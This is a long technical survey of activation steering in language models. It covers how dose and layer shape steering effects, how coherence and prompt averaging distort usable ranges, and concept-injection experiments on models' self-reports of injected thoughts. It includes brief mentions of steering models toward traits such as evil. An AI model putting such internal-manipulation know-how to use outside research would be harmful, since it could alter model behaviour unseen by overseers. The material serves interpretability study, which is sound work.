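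In Qwen2.5-7B, formality peaked at a dose of 0.04 to 0.055 and then reversed. In Llama-3.1-8B, it kept rising until coherence failed. The last coherent dose was 0.197, about 3.6 times the upper end of Qwen's peak range. A search that stops once the effect stops growing would suit Qwen, but Llama's text would break down before the search found a peak.

bamdad attributes the different shapes to the models' architectures. That is more than one vector per model and concept can establish, because the vectors differ as well. As a check, bamdad extracted the formality vectors again from random subsets of the 69 example pairs. With 90% of the pairs, the new vectors agreed well with each other (average cosines of 0.97 for Qwen and 0.83 for Llama), but any two such subsets share most of their pairs. With 70%, the figures fell to between 0.55 and 0.64. The contrast in shape is also weaker than it sounds,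 since Qwen's effect reversed as its text degenerated. The difference in dose is the firmer finding.

A third model, Mistral-7B, gave a flat curve for formality because the steering vector was unstable. Repeated extraction produced formality vectors that pointed in nearly opposite directions, with cosines as low as −0.81, while the sentiment vector for the same model was stable and worked. Repeating the extraction matters for any sweep that finds no effect, since an unstable vector and a model that can't be steered both give a flat curve.

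The same model can also have different ceilings for different vectors. Louapre's best setting in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was about 0.57 of the activation norm, almost three times the highest dose at which bamdad's Llama stayed coherent. The ceiling can change during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) steered towards evil copies of Apertus-8B saved at different stages of training. A coefficient of 0.5 worked on later copies but destroyed coherence in those trained on up to 4.2 trillion tokens, so the experiment had to use 0.2. How the model is used matters too, since Pinto found that the midpoints shifted between chat and agent use.

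### Methods with a wider range

The clearest case of a broad range comes from *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026). At every token, their method, USteer, computes the direction that would most increase a measure of the model's confidence and takes a step of length α in that direction, rather than using a fixed steering vector. They applied it to the last three intermediate layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at strengths from 0 to 0.5 and measured accuracy on a commonsense test and a mathematics test.

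With USteer, accuracy varied smoothly with strength and stayed above the unsteered model's over a broad range, starting to decline at 0.5. If every strength from 0.1 to 0.4 counts as working, the range is at least fourfold. But at the chosen strengths, the model answered only about 38 more of 1,221 commonsense questions and 27 more of 1,319 mathematics questions correctly. USteer improves something the model can already do, whereas the Eiffel Tower vector has to introduce a topic that would otherwise be absent. There was no separate coherence score, but a garbled answer would normally count as wrong.

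No single strength suited every task, even though this model had a broad usable range on one of them. Its best values ran from 0.03 to 0.3 across four tests. For Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, they ran from 0.3 to 0.9, the highest value tested.

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports a threefold range of strengths for a method that steers towards one value while correcting for side effects on others. The method's advantage over uncorrected steering grew from 7.3 points at a strength of 15 to 21.0 points at 45. This is evidence, from only 20 questions per setting, that the method beats uncorrected steering throughout that range, but it does not locate either end of the usable range. *PERSONA* (2026) found that personality traits grew steadily stronger from α = −1 to α = 2, and the results were consistent across three judge models. The sweep stopped at 2,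 so it does not locate an upper limit.

| Sweep | Layers steered | Readout | Working doses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louapre, Eiffel Tower | 15 | Judge's score for the concept | 5 to 10 | About 2 |
| Liscio and colleagues, Llama 8B, security | One layer | Probe on activations | Between 3 and 4, if any | Below 1.33 |
| Liscio and colleagues, Llama 8B, self-direction | One layer | Probe on activations | 4 to 5 or higher | At least 1.25 |
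| Liu and colleagues, Llama 1B | Last three intermediate layers | Accuracy | 0.1 to 0.4 | At least 4, if all beat the baseline |

Louapre also tried clamping the same feature's activation to a fixed value instead of adding to it, which makes the push smaller when the feature is already active. At a strength of 8.5, clamping produced more mentions of the tower than adding did, with no loss of fluency or instruction following. An earlier benchmark, AxBench, had found the opposite for Gemma models. Lowering the sampling temperature and penalising repeated words then improved fluency without making the concept appear less often. Louapre tested all this at one strength, so the results show better answers inside the window but not how far its edges moved.

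Comparing steering methods at equal α can mislead. Liscio and colleagues tested an adaptive version of steering that multiplies α by a factor between 0 and 1, which is smaller when the activation already points towards the target. Steering Llama 8B towards security at α = 5 left its coherence at 40.5 with the adaptive version and 11.6 with the plain one. But the adaptive version halves α when the activation is at right angles to the vector, so a nominal α of 5 becomes 2.5. The method can therefore seem to tolerate a higher α only because it steers less.

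A fairer test compares methods at the same coherence. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds the strength at which each method reaches a chosen coherence score, then compares how strongly the trait appears there. *Persona Dosing* (2026) takes the strongest expression of each trait that a method reaches with an average coherence of at least 75. For evil in Qwen, difference-of-means steering reached only 3.3 out of 100, while the paper's own method reached 71.5. Whether a model has a useful range of strengths for a trait can therefore depend on the steering method.

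### How strictly coherence is scored

The choice of 75 as the coherence floor affects the upper edge of the usable range. In the universalism runs of Liscio and colleagues, Llama 70B scored 68.1 at α = 4, which counts as generally coherent on their scale but is below 75. With linear interpolation between the tested strengths, lowering the floor from 80 to 50 moves the upper edge in that case from about 3.5 to 4.4. For Llama 8B and security, where coherence falls more steeply, the edge moves only from about 3.2 to 3.7.

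Researchers also differ in how they treat broken answers. *Look Before You Steer* removes them before computing the refusal rate. If 90 of 100 answers are broken and 5 of the other 10 are refusals, the refusal rate is 50% when the broken answers are dropped and 5% when they count as failures, so the same data can put a dose well inside the window or far outside it. Without a coherence check, the result can be meaningless. At layer 2 of Mistral, bamdad recorded a formality effect of 15.6, on a score meant to run from 0 to 5, for text that was repetitive and degenerate.

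Longer tests are also stricter. Liscio and colleagues found that adaptive steering tended to collapse in the later turns of a conversation, so a test of a single answer could have given a higher upper limit for the usable range.

### Averaging over prompts

In the Eiffel Tower experiments, the best strength depended on the prompt. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as a large metal structure, but at 11 it produced gibberish. When Louapre asked for business ideas, the model gave a nearly ordinary answer at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. Neither strength worked for both prompts. The average success rate across the two prompts is 50% at both strengths, which suggests that strength had no effect, even though it changed the result for each prompt.

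With many prompts, the same thing happens more gradually. Suppose that the success rate on each prompt is a bell curve in the logarithm of the dose, with height p and standard deviation s. If the best doses for different prompts also follow a bell curve on that scale, with standard deviation τ, the average over prompts is a lower and wider bell curve:

width = √(s² + τ²), height = p·s / √(s² + τ²)

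If p = 90%, s = 0.2 and τ = 0.35, about two thirds of the best doses fall within a factor of 1.4 of the centre. On a single prompt, success stays above half its peak over a 1.6-fold range of doses. The averaged curve stays above half its peak over a 2.6-fold range, but it peaks at only 45%. An experimenter using the averaged curve would therefore overestimate the window for any one prompt if they measured width at half the peak, and would find no window if they required a 50% success rate, even though every prompt has a dose that works 90% of the time.

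Averaging across prompts also blurs the lower edge of the usable range. If the model switched abruptly on every prompt, but at a different strength for each, the average would still rise smoothly. The smooth accuracy curves of Liu and colleagues average over more than a thousand questions, so they are compatible with sudden changes on individual questions.

The problem also affects how researchers choose a strength. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts each validation question at a strength of 15 and lowers it by one until the model stops repeating itself. It then averages these final strengths and uses the result on the test questions. If the final strengths are spread evenly around their average, that average is too high for about half of the questions.

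*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), a sweep of seven models, had a related problem with its 20 subject areas. If each area has its own interval of strengths, no single setting can deliver the average of the resulting ranges. The paper therefore looks for one layer and one interval that work best across all areas together. The result is realistic for someone who has to use a fixed strength, but it can hide how sharply the model responds in any one area. Measuring that sharpness requires plotting each area's curve separately, or aligning the curves at their own midpoints before averaging.

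## Why an effect appears at some layers and not others

Most of the sweeps above held the layer fixed and varied the strength, but an effect can also be confined to a few layers. In Claude Opus 4.1, Lindsey found that reports of injected thoughts peaked about two thirds of the way through the model. In the main experiment testing whether Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, can tell which part of a prompt was injected, it could do so only when the injection was in the first few layers. A vector can fail at a layer because of how the model processes it there, or because the strength was too low for that layer. In the second case, the failure isn't evidence about what the layer does.

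### What can go wrong at a given layer

Steering may fail at an early layer because the model has not yet computed the concept. Early layers work mostly with the words of the text and their immediate context, and the model computes more abstract properties later. If no direction at layer 3 represents the concept, a difference of means will still produce a vector, but it will reflect something else, such as a difference in vocabulary.

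In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found information that becomes clear at a particular layer. They disturbed the activation at one of ten positions in a prompt and recorded the residual stream at the prompt's last token. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, the ten cases largely overlapped at layer 16 but formed ten separate clusters at layer 17. A vector for "position 6" extracted from the last token at layer 10 would therefore contain little information about the position.

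An injection can also come too late for the layers that would use it. Information moves between tokens only through attention heads, small units within each layer that read from earlier tokens. In Llama, Zou and colleagues found a single head in layer 17 that helps select which position the model reports. When they forced this head to attend to a different position, the model named that position in 70% of trials and the position they had disturbed in 4%. The head reads the stream as it enters layer 17, so a vector added to an earlier token after that point cannot reach the head at any strength.

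Later layers may also weaken the disturbance, either by diluting it or by cancelling it. Suppose a push of length 5 is added at right angles to an activation of length 2. The cosine similarity between the steered and original activations is then 0.37. If the original activation grows to 15 over the following layers while the push stays at 5, the push is diluted and the cosine rises to 0.95. The stream appears almost recovered by this measure, although no layer has removed any of the push. In cancellation, later layers write updates that oppose the push, which shrinks it along the injected direction.

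A steering vector near the end of the model acts almost directly on the output tokens. After the last layer, only rescaling and the output matrix remain, so a vector added there directly makes certain tokens more likely. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied steering vectors trained to improve reasoning and found that the one in the last layer acted mainly on the first generated token, boosting words such as "To" and "Step". The vector one layer earlier left attention patterns mostly unchanged and worked through the feed-forward part of the layer and the output matrix.

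Similarly, when Lindsey injected concepts in very late layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without recognising an injected thought, or recognised it only after the word had appeared. An experimenter who counts mentions of the word could therefore find an effect at later layers than one who requires recognition.

The vector can affect the answer by this direct route only if the experimenter adds it at the token from which the model predicts the next one. A vector added only at earlier tokens has to influence the answer through attention in the remaining layers. Lindsey steered throughout the response, whereas the experiments on locating an injection steered only part of the prompt. That difference may partly explain why the peak is late in Claude and early in Llama, though the models and tasks also differ.

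### Extracting and injecting at the same layer

Lindsey computed each concept vector at the layer where it was later injected and pointed out that a layer may therefore work well because it is good for representing the concept, for processing the injection, or for both. Zou and colleagues used the same design.

A curve of steering success by layer can be misleading because it can peak at a layer where neither the quality of the extracted vector nor the later layers' ability to use it is highest. As a made-up example, suppose that vector quality is 0.2 at layer 4, 0.6 at layer 12 and 0.9 at layer 24, while the later layers' ability to use the vector falls from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.2. If success is the product of the two, it is 0.18, 0.36 and 0.18 at those layers, with the peak at layer 12.

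Researchers can help distinguish extraction problems from injection problems by varying the two layers independently and reporting every combination. If vectors extracted at layer 4 fail when injected there, but vectors from layer 12 work, then layer 4 can process the concept and the problem was extraction. If the layer 12 vectors also fail, the result is harder to interpret, because a direction that represents a concept at one layer may mean something slightly different at another.

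Rescaling the vectors can hide a poor extraction. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that the lengths of its vectors varied more than a hundredfold across layers, so it scaled each to length 1. Afterwards, a vector from a faint, noisy difference is as long as one from a clear difference. Repeating the extraction on subsets of the data, as bamdad did for formality, would show which layers give unstable vectors.

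### A fixed push is usually a smaller dose in later layers

The norm of the residual stream generally grows with depth because each layer adds to it. A steering vector with norm 20 is a relative dose of 0.5 at a layer where the typical activation norm is 40, but only 0.1 at a later layer where it is 200. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, it turns the activation by 27 degrees at the earlier layer and 6 degrees at the later one. Matching the earlier layer's relative dose at the later layer would take a vector with norm 100.

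Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, derived the general rule. To bring an activation of norm r from a cosine of c with the steering direction to a cosine of γ, the required strength is

α = r · (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

The steering strength α needed to turn an activation from a given starting angle to a given target angle is proportional to the activation's norm r. A constant α across layers therefore produces a smaller turn where the norm is larger.

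How much the norm grows across layers depends on the model. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured a 4.4-fold increase over the layers it analysed in Qwen3-8B-Base, 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small and 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B. The Eiffel Tower experiments measured the norm in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the opening of *Moby Dick*. There it rises roughly in a straight line and is about equal to the layer number, so it is around 5 at layer 5 and around 25 at layer 25.

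The forum post *calibrating activation vectors using norm* describes a test in four models from different families that scaled steering strength to each layer's mean norm. All four models collapsed at three times the base setting. This suggests that scaling by norm makes models easier to compare, but the experiment steered the layers from 40 to 90% of each model's depth at once, so it cannot show how individual layers differ.

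In ordinary steering of Gemma 2 2B, *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that later layers generally gave better accuracy than early ones, and that large coefficients hurt most in early layers. The paper explained this pattern by the growth of the norm across layers. That growth would make early layers more sensitive, because a fixed coefficient is larger relative to the norm there. It is less clear whether the growth is large enough to explain the pattern, since *Intrinsic Structure* found so little of it in the same model.

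Experimenters have to measure the norm on the same version of the model they steer, including any compression. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports a norm of about 430 at layer 10 of its Qwen model, compared with about 50 in uncompressed models. The paper attributes the difference to storing the weights in four-bit form. A strength of 60 in that model gave the same relative dose as a strength of 2 in Llama, about 0.14, and the effects were qualitatively the same.

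The norm used to scale the dose also has to come from the right tokens. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the norm of the first token, a marker that the tokenizer adds automatically, peaks at 310 times the usual size at layer 2. In a prompt of 100 tokens, that one token would raise the average norm about fourfold, and dividing by this average would turn a true dose of 2 into a reported dose of 0.49. Gemma has a milder outlier, but its norms vary more from text to text. At three quarters of the model's depth, Aparin and Gaintseva found that the norm of the last prompt token had a standard deviation of 5 to 13% of its mean in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, depending on the collection of texts, and 17 to 88% in Gemma 2 9B. Scaling by a single average per layer therefore works tolerably for Llama, but doses in Gemma have to be scaled by the norm of each token.

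### Locating an injection in Llama 3.1 8B

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the sharpest layer patterns in concept injection. When the researchers simply asked the model whether it noticed an injection, a general shift towards "yes" could explain its answers, so they designed two tasks in which saying yes more often would not help.

In the localisation task, the prompt contains ten short neutral sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." The researchers add a concept vector to the tokens of one sentence. The prompt ends with a prepared answer that affirms the injection and stops before the sentence number, and the number with the highest logit counts as the model's choice. The researchers repeat the test with the vector added to each sentence in turn, leaving the text unchanged, so always choosing the same sentence would score only 10%.

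Hahami and colleagues tested eleven layers from 0 to 20 and seven strengths from 2 to 20, with 500 predictions per setting. Accuracy reached 88% at layer 2 and strength 5, 76% at layer 3 and strength 5, and 65% at layer 4 and strength 8. From layer 11 onwards, accuracy was at or below chance. Luck cannot explain the peak, since a setting with a true accuracy of 10% would almost never score above 15% in 500 predictions. The vectors for "Origami" at layer 0 and "Illusions" at layer 1 both reached 100% accuracy at strength 2.

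In the other task, the model must say which of two sentences received the stronger injection. The researchers inject the same vector into both sentences at different strengths, such as 3 and 7, then swap the strengths and ask again. They subtract the model's preference between the answers "1" and "2" without injection, and count a response as correct if the remaining difference favours the right sentence. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. At layer 3, accuracy was 83% for strengths 3 and 7 and 73% for 2 and 6, but it averaged 47% between layers 15 and 30.

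The subtraction makes this second result somewhat weaker. If the model is strongly biased toward answering "1", an injection can move the logits in the right direction without changing the answer. The 83% measures how often the injection moved the logits toward the correct answer, and the model's answers could be right less often. The localisation task doesn't use this subtraction.

### Attention routing and residual recovery

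According to Hahami and colleagues, the early-layer pattern arises because only an early injection leaves enough time for an answer to form before the disturbance fades. Attention heads detect the disturbed sentence and pass the information to the end of the prompt, where later layers gradually turn it into an answer. Meanwhile, the residual stream returns towards its normal course.

They tested this on a five-sentence version of the task, injecting at layer 2 with a strength of 6. For each of the model's 1,024 heads, they measured where attention from the final token increased most. For all 32 heads in layer 3, this was the correct sentence every time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The rate was 67 to 97% for heads in layers 4 to 8 and averaged 37% for those in layers 20 to 31.

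They then applied the logit lens, which passes the residual stream at an intermediate layer through the model's final normalisation and output matrix to see which answer the model would give at that point. This produced the correct sentence in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20, so the model takes many layers to turn the signal into an answer.

Later layers seem to cancel part of the injection. The cosine similarity between the streams with and without the injection rose back towards 1, which dilution alone could produce. But the difference between them along the injected direction also shrank roughly exponentially, and dilution would have left that difference unchanged.

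If cancellation were the only factor, however, later injections would work better, because a vector added at layer 2 passes through 29 more layers that can weaken it, while one added at layer 20 passes through only 11. The explanation therefore also depends on how many layers the model needs to form an answer. Hahami and colleagues put this at 10 to 15, but an injection at layer 11 fails even though 20 layers remain. Layer 11 also comes before the layer-17 head that Zou and colleagues identified, and before layers 13 to 16, where they found a group of heads that influence whether the model reports any position at all.

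The missing step could be in an earlier layer. Zou and colleagues noticed that the layer-17 head attends to the token just after the disturbed one, so earlier heads must first copy the signal to that token. If most of that copying happens between layers 3 and 8, where Hahami and colleagues saw the strongest tracking, an injection at layer 11 would come too late for it. Checking this would require repeating the attention measurements with later injections, since the tracking and logit-lens results both come from injections at layer 2.

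Injecting a vector at middle layers can produce an effect in some models and tasks. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B detected earlier injections with 75% accuracy under one of the prompts tested, with the vector added at layers 26 to 53 of 80. As a share of total depth, that range starts about where localisation fails in the 8B model. But the larger model has more layers left afterwards, and it received the vector at 28 layers rather than one.

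### How much of the layer pattern could be dose

Hahami and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 and used the same strengths at every layer. Because the norm of Llama's activations grows with depth, injections at later layers were weaker relative to those activations. Some of the apparent effect of layer could therefore be an effect of dose, although this is an inference from their design and not a point they make.

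The rule that Llama's norm is roughly equal to the layer number gives a rough idea of the size of the problem in the localisation task:

| Injection layer | Approximate norm | Relative dose at strength 5 | Relative dose at strength 20, the highest tested | Strength needed for a relative dose of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.25 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 20 |
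| 11 | 11 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 28 |
| 14 | 14 | 0.36 | 1.4 | 35 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 50 |

The accuracies of 88%, 76% and 65% at layers 2, 3 and 4 came at relative doses of about 2.5, 1.7 and 2. No strength tested gave layers 14, 17 or 20 a dose that high, so the chance-level results there could come from weak injections.

Layer 11 is a problem for this explanation. At a strength of 20, its relative dose was about 1.8, within the range that worked at layers 2 to 4, but accuracy was still no better than chance. However, this objection rests on one grid point and on a rule of thumb that may be inaccurate at the lowest layers. If the true norms at layers 2 to 4 are half as large as assumed, the successful doses were between 3.3 and 5, and all the doses tested at layer 11 were well below that range.

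Dose is a more serious concern in the strength comparison, which used strengths no higher than 8. Strengths of 3 and 7 are about 1 and 2.3 times the norm at layer 3, but only 0.2 and 0.47 times the norm at layer 15. Matching the successful layer 3 comparison would take strengths of 15 and 35 at layer 15. At layer 30, by contrast, the setup itself makes failure almost inevitable, because the vector is added only to the two sentences and just one layer remains to carry its effect to the end of the prompt.

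Zou and colleagues come closest to separating the two explanations. They gave Llama a similar task with ten single words instead of sentences, allowed it to answer "none", and set the strength relative to the activation's own norm. After testing every layer at strengths from 1 to 8, they chose the combination with the best accuracy:

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer | Best strength, as a multiple of the norm |
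|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 0 | 5 |

This procedure should have removed any advantage that early layers had only because they received larger relative doses. The best layer was still at or near the beginning in all three models, so processing probably accounts for a good part of the pattern. Vector length alone does not explain the results either. With numbered positions, Llama located 72% of injections of new test concepts, which came from a pool the researchers had selected for high accuracy, but only 7% of random vectors of the same length.

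The published results include only the best-performing combination for each model, so layer 10 could have come a close second or failed completely. The sweep included no strength below the full norm, and the best-performing strengths are very high. At six times the norm, the original activation contributes only about 16% of the length after rescaling, so the injection nearly replaces the word's activation.

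Testing every combination of layer and relative dose would show how much of the pattern is due to dose. For Llama, the grid could cover every second layer from 0 to 30 at relative doses of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, for a total of 112 settings. Ten concepts with 500 predictions each would bring the total to 560,000 predictions, fewer than the 770,000 forward passes that Hahami and colleagues ran for localisation. The experiment should measure the norm on the tokens that receive the vector, and should run random vectors through the same grid.

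If dose explains the pattern, the accuracy curves for different layers should coincide when plotted against relative dose. If processing explains it, the curves for late layers should stay near 10% at every dose. Both could also contribute, and the curves might then peak at similar doses but with lower peaks at later layers. Rerunning the grid with every vector extracted at one fixed layer would show whether any remaining difference comes from the quality of the vectors or from how the model processes them.

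## Concept injection: self-reports that appear at a few strengths

Picking out which of ten sentences received an injection is a forced choice, so a model can succeed without reporting that it noticed anything. When Lindsey asked for such a report, Claude Opus 4.1 gave a correct one in only about 20% of trials, even at the best layer and strength, and most of the successes came at strengths 2 and 4.

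### The injected-thoughts experiment

The prompt is a short conversation in which a user claims to be an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind. The user says that half of the trials will contain a thought about a specific word and half will not, then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" Steering begins at the line break before this question and continues through every token of the model's reply.

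Lindsey made 50 concept vectors from a random list of words, including dust, trumpets, secrecy and bread. For each combination of model, layer and strength (1, 2, 4 or 8), the model answered 50 times, each time with a randomly drawn vector. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged the answers. A success had to meet four conditions:

- The model affirms that it notices an injected thought.
- It names the right concept, or a closely related one.
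- It reports noticing the thought before it mentions the concept, or in the same breath.
- The answer is coherent, with no garbled text or hallucinations.

The model must report the injection before it names the concept, which guards against a model inferring the injection from its own output. When a vector for amphitheatres was injected at a late layer, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then said that something was odd, which the judge counts as a failure.

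A rate of 20% in 50 trials is 10 successes, which is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 33%. Luck might have raised the rate at the best setting somewhat, but it cannot have produced the whole effect. Ten successes is about twice the best chance result in the earlier example of a search over 160 settings, and to succeed by chance here, the model would also have to name the right word.

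### Failures on either side of the window

At low strengths, the model usually reports no injected thought. The strength it needs to report one varies by concept, so the 20% figure is an average over concepts with different thresholds. Lindsey also says that strengths 2 and 4 worked most often, so 1 and 8 may have worked occasionally.

Sometimes the vector changes the text without producing a self-report. With "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". In that trial, at least, the injection was strong enough to affect the model's wording but not its answer.

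At high strengths, the model writes about the concept instead of reporting a thought about it. With "dust", it described a faint speck of dust as if seeing one, and with "vegetables" it wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Stronger steering often gave garbled text. The dust answer is readable but still fails as a self-report, so the upper edge of the window can begin before the language breaks down.

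### Lindsey's controls

Without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials, though their true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. Some of Anthropic's "helpful-only" variants, trained to avoid refusals, gave many false positives. Base models, which were trained only to predict text, also gave many false positives, and none of them detected injections more often than it gave false positives.

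Lindsey tested whether the vectors simply make "yes" more likely by injecting them while asking 20 unrelated questions with the answer "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater or whether the model is human. The model did not answer "yes" more often. Very strong steering produced answers that were neither yes nor no, but steering at strength 2 did not.

The model might also say yes because that lets it talk about the injected concept. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt to tell the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The success rate was still 18% in 50 trials.

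When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 a vaguer question, whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection at the best layer and strength 2 raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%. Only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept. Injection can thus make a model say "yes" more often without a matching increase in correct reports, at least for a question that the model doesn't firmly answer "no" to without an injection.

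Random vectors triggered 9 reports in 100 trials when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and shorter ones had no effect. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at strength 4. In both cases, the words in the model's reports, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made up the words, though it may still have detected a real disturbance. A random direction has no correct name, so the 9% is not directly comparable with the 20%. The result does suggest that the threshold depends on the vector, because a concept vector of this length overwhelms the model, while a random vector of the same length is barely enough to trigger reports.

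### What the published sweep leaves open

The main plot of success by layer shows Opus 4.1 at strength 2. A layer that needed strength 4 would look inactive on this plot, even though strength 4 did about as well overall. Strength 2 may also be a different relative dose at each layer.

The sharpness of the peak is also uncertain, because each layer had only 50 trials. If one layer gave 10 successes and its neighbour gave 5, the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors.

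The best layer also depends on the task. In a separate experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word as the model's own answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but tended to accept it as intended if Lindsey had injected the matching concept beforehand. The injection had the strongest effect at an earlier layer than the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts. There may be no single layer at which the model can generally report on its internal state.

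Models are compared at their own best layer and strength, which is fairer than using one fixed setting. But a model that succeeded only at strengths between 4.5 and 7 would still rank with models that lack the ability, because that range lies between two tested strengths.

The nine production models range from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Lindsey ran the experiments before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% figure may not hold for later models.

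### A circuit for detection in Gemma 3 27B

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, searched for the mechanism behind the reports, which Lindsey's experiments had not done. They studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, using nearly the same prompt and the same method for making the vectors, but with 500 concepts. They scored detection, where the model coherently reports an injected thought, separately from full success, where it must also identify the right concept.

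The rest of the study used layer 37 and strength 4 by default because this combination gave the highest rate of full success. Layer 37 is 60% of the way through the model, close to where the peak was in Opus 4.1. Strength 4 is also one of the two strengths that worked best for Lindsey, who used the same unit.

The sweep at layer 37 covered strengths 1, 2, 4 and 8. Detection was 10.8% at strength 2 and averaged 38.2% at strength 4. If detection followed a logistic curve from 0 to 100%, these two points would imply a steepness k of about 2.4, and raising detection from 10% to 90% would take more than a sixfold increase in dose. That is a gradual rise, although averaging over concepts, like averaging over prompts, can hide steeper curves for individual concepts.

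Detection rates varied widely between concepts. At strength 4, with 100 trials per concept, the model detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 concepts never. It detected garlic in 100% of trials and trees in 97%, but never detected irony, silk or mirrors. Opus 4.1, by contrast, did best with abstract nouns such as justice and betrayal. Vector length explains little of the variation, since its correlation with the detection rate was −0.15.

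The layer sweep suggests that the window is also narrow because full success requires both detecting the injected thought and naming it, which work best at different layers. Detection was highest for injections in the middle layers. Macar and colleagues tested naming separately by writing the beginning of the answer themselves, up to the point where the model had to name the thought, and found that naming improved towards the late layers. Full success can therefore peak at a layer that is best for neither detection nor naming.

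The false-positive rate was 0% when trials were numbered 1 to 10, as in the main experiments. With some other numbers, the model reported thoughts that had not been injected. "Trial 30", for example, reliably produced a report about apples. A 0% false-positive rate on one set of prompts therefore may not hold if even the trial number changes.

To find the circuit, Macar and colleagues used transcoders, networks that imitate the feed-forward part of a layer with features that researchers can examine one at a time. They describe a process in two stages:

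1. Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers", mostly in the layers just after the injection, respond to it. Each one responds to particular directions, and its activation grows with steering strength.
2. The evidence carriers turn down a small group of "gate" features in layers 45 to 61. The gates are active by default and push the model towards "No", so turning them down allows it to report a thought.

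The researchers tested this by resetting features to the values they have without an injection, while leaving the concept vector in place. Resetting the top 200 gates cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, and resetting about 441,000 evidence carriers cut it from 38.6% to 13.8%. When they instead copied the gates' values from steered runs into runs without an injection, the model reported a thought in up to 25.1% of cases. The gates therefore account for much, but not all, of the effect.

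A general push towards "yes" would not easily explain these results. When the researchers reset the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes", detection hardly changed. They also steered both ways along the difference between pairs of concepts that the model usually detects. If a single direction controlled the answer, steering could trigger detection only one way, but it did so both ways in 23.3% of pairs.

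The evidence on other strengths is more limited. The researchers measured the top-ranked gate's activation over a range of positive and negative strengths, for five concepts that the model usually detects and five that it usually misses. Activation was highest without steering and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. For six concepts, they repeated the measurement with the evidence carriers reset, which roughly doubled the gate's activation at strength 4.

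The detection tests used the default strength of 4. They show that the gates matter where the effect is strongest, but not whether the same gates explain the occasional detections at strength 2 or what goes wrong at strength 8. Resetting the gates at those strengths would be a fairly small addition to the experiment.

### A signal that sampled answers miss

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the opening exchange, then removed the vector and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. The model could get information about the injection only from the keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens. They began the reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next token would be "yes", rather than sampling answers.

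With a plain description of the experiment, that probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. An experimenter would need roughly 39,000 sampled answers in each condition to detect this difference with 80% power.

The researchers then added a document to the prompt. It explained how information from earlier tokens can reach later ones and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" was now 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one, though "no" was still more likely on average.

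The document raised the starting probability of "yes" to 0.8%, and it also made the injection affect the answer much more strongly. In the plain condition, the injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 1.5, which would have raised 0.8% to only about 1.2%. With the document, the injection multiplied the odds by about 80. These figures are rough because they come from probabilities averaged over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector, but the gap is too large for the averaging to explain.

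The signal was clearer inside the model than in its output. Using the logit lens, the researchers found that the difference between injected and uninjected runs emerged at about layer 48 of 64. It was largest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%. It then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. The pattern was similar across prompts.

The internal signal also carried some information about which concept the researchers had injected. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list and applied the logit lens to its choice of number. Perfect identification of the nine concepts would give 3.17 bits of information. The result was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. Programming and truth were almost always identified correctly, but cats and bread almost never were, even with the document.

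Lindsey's unrelated questions had answers that were firmly "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also included questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and the injection raised "yes" by as much as 25.8 percentage points on those. The question about injection rose more, by 39.1 points, with the informative document, but with several other prompts "yes" rose more on the confusing questions. Replications by other researchers have raised similar doubts about what a "yes" means.

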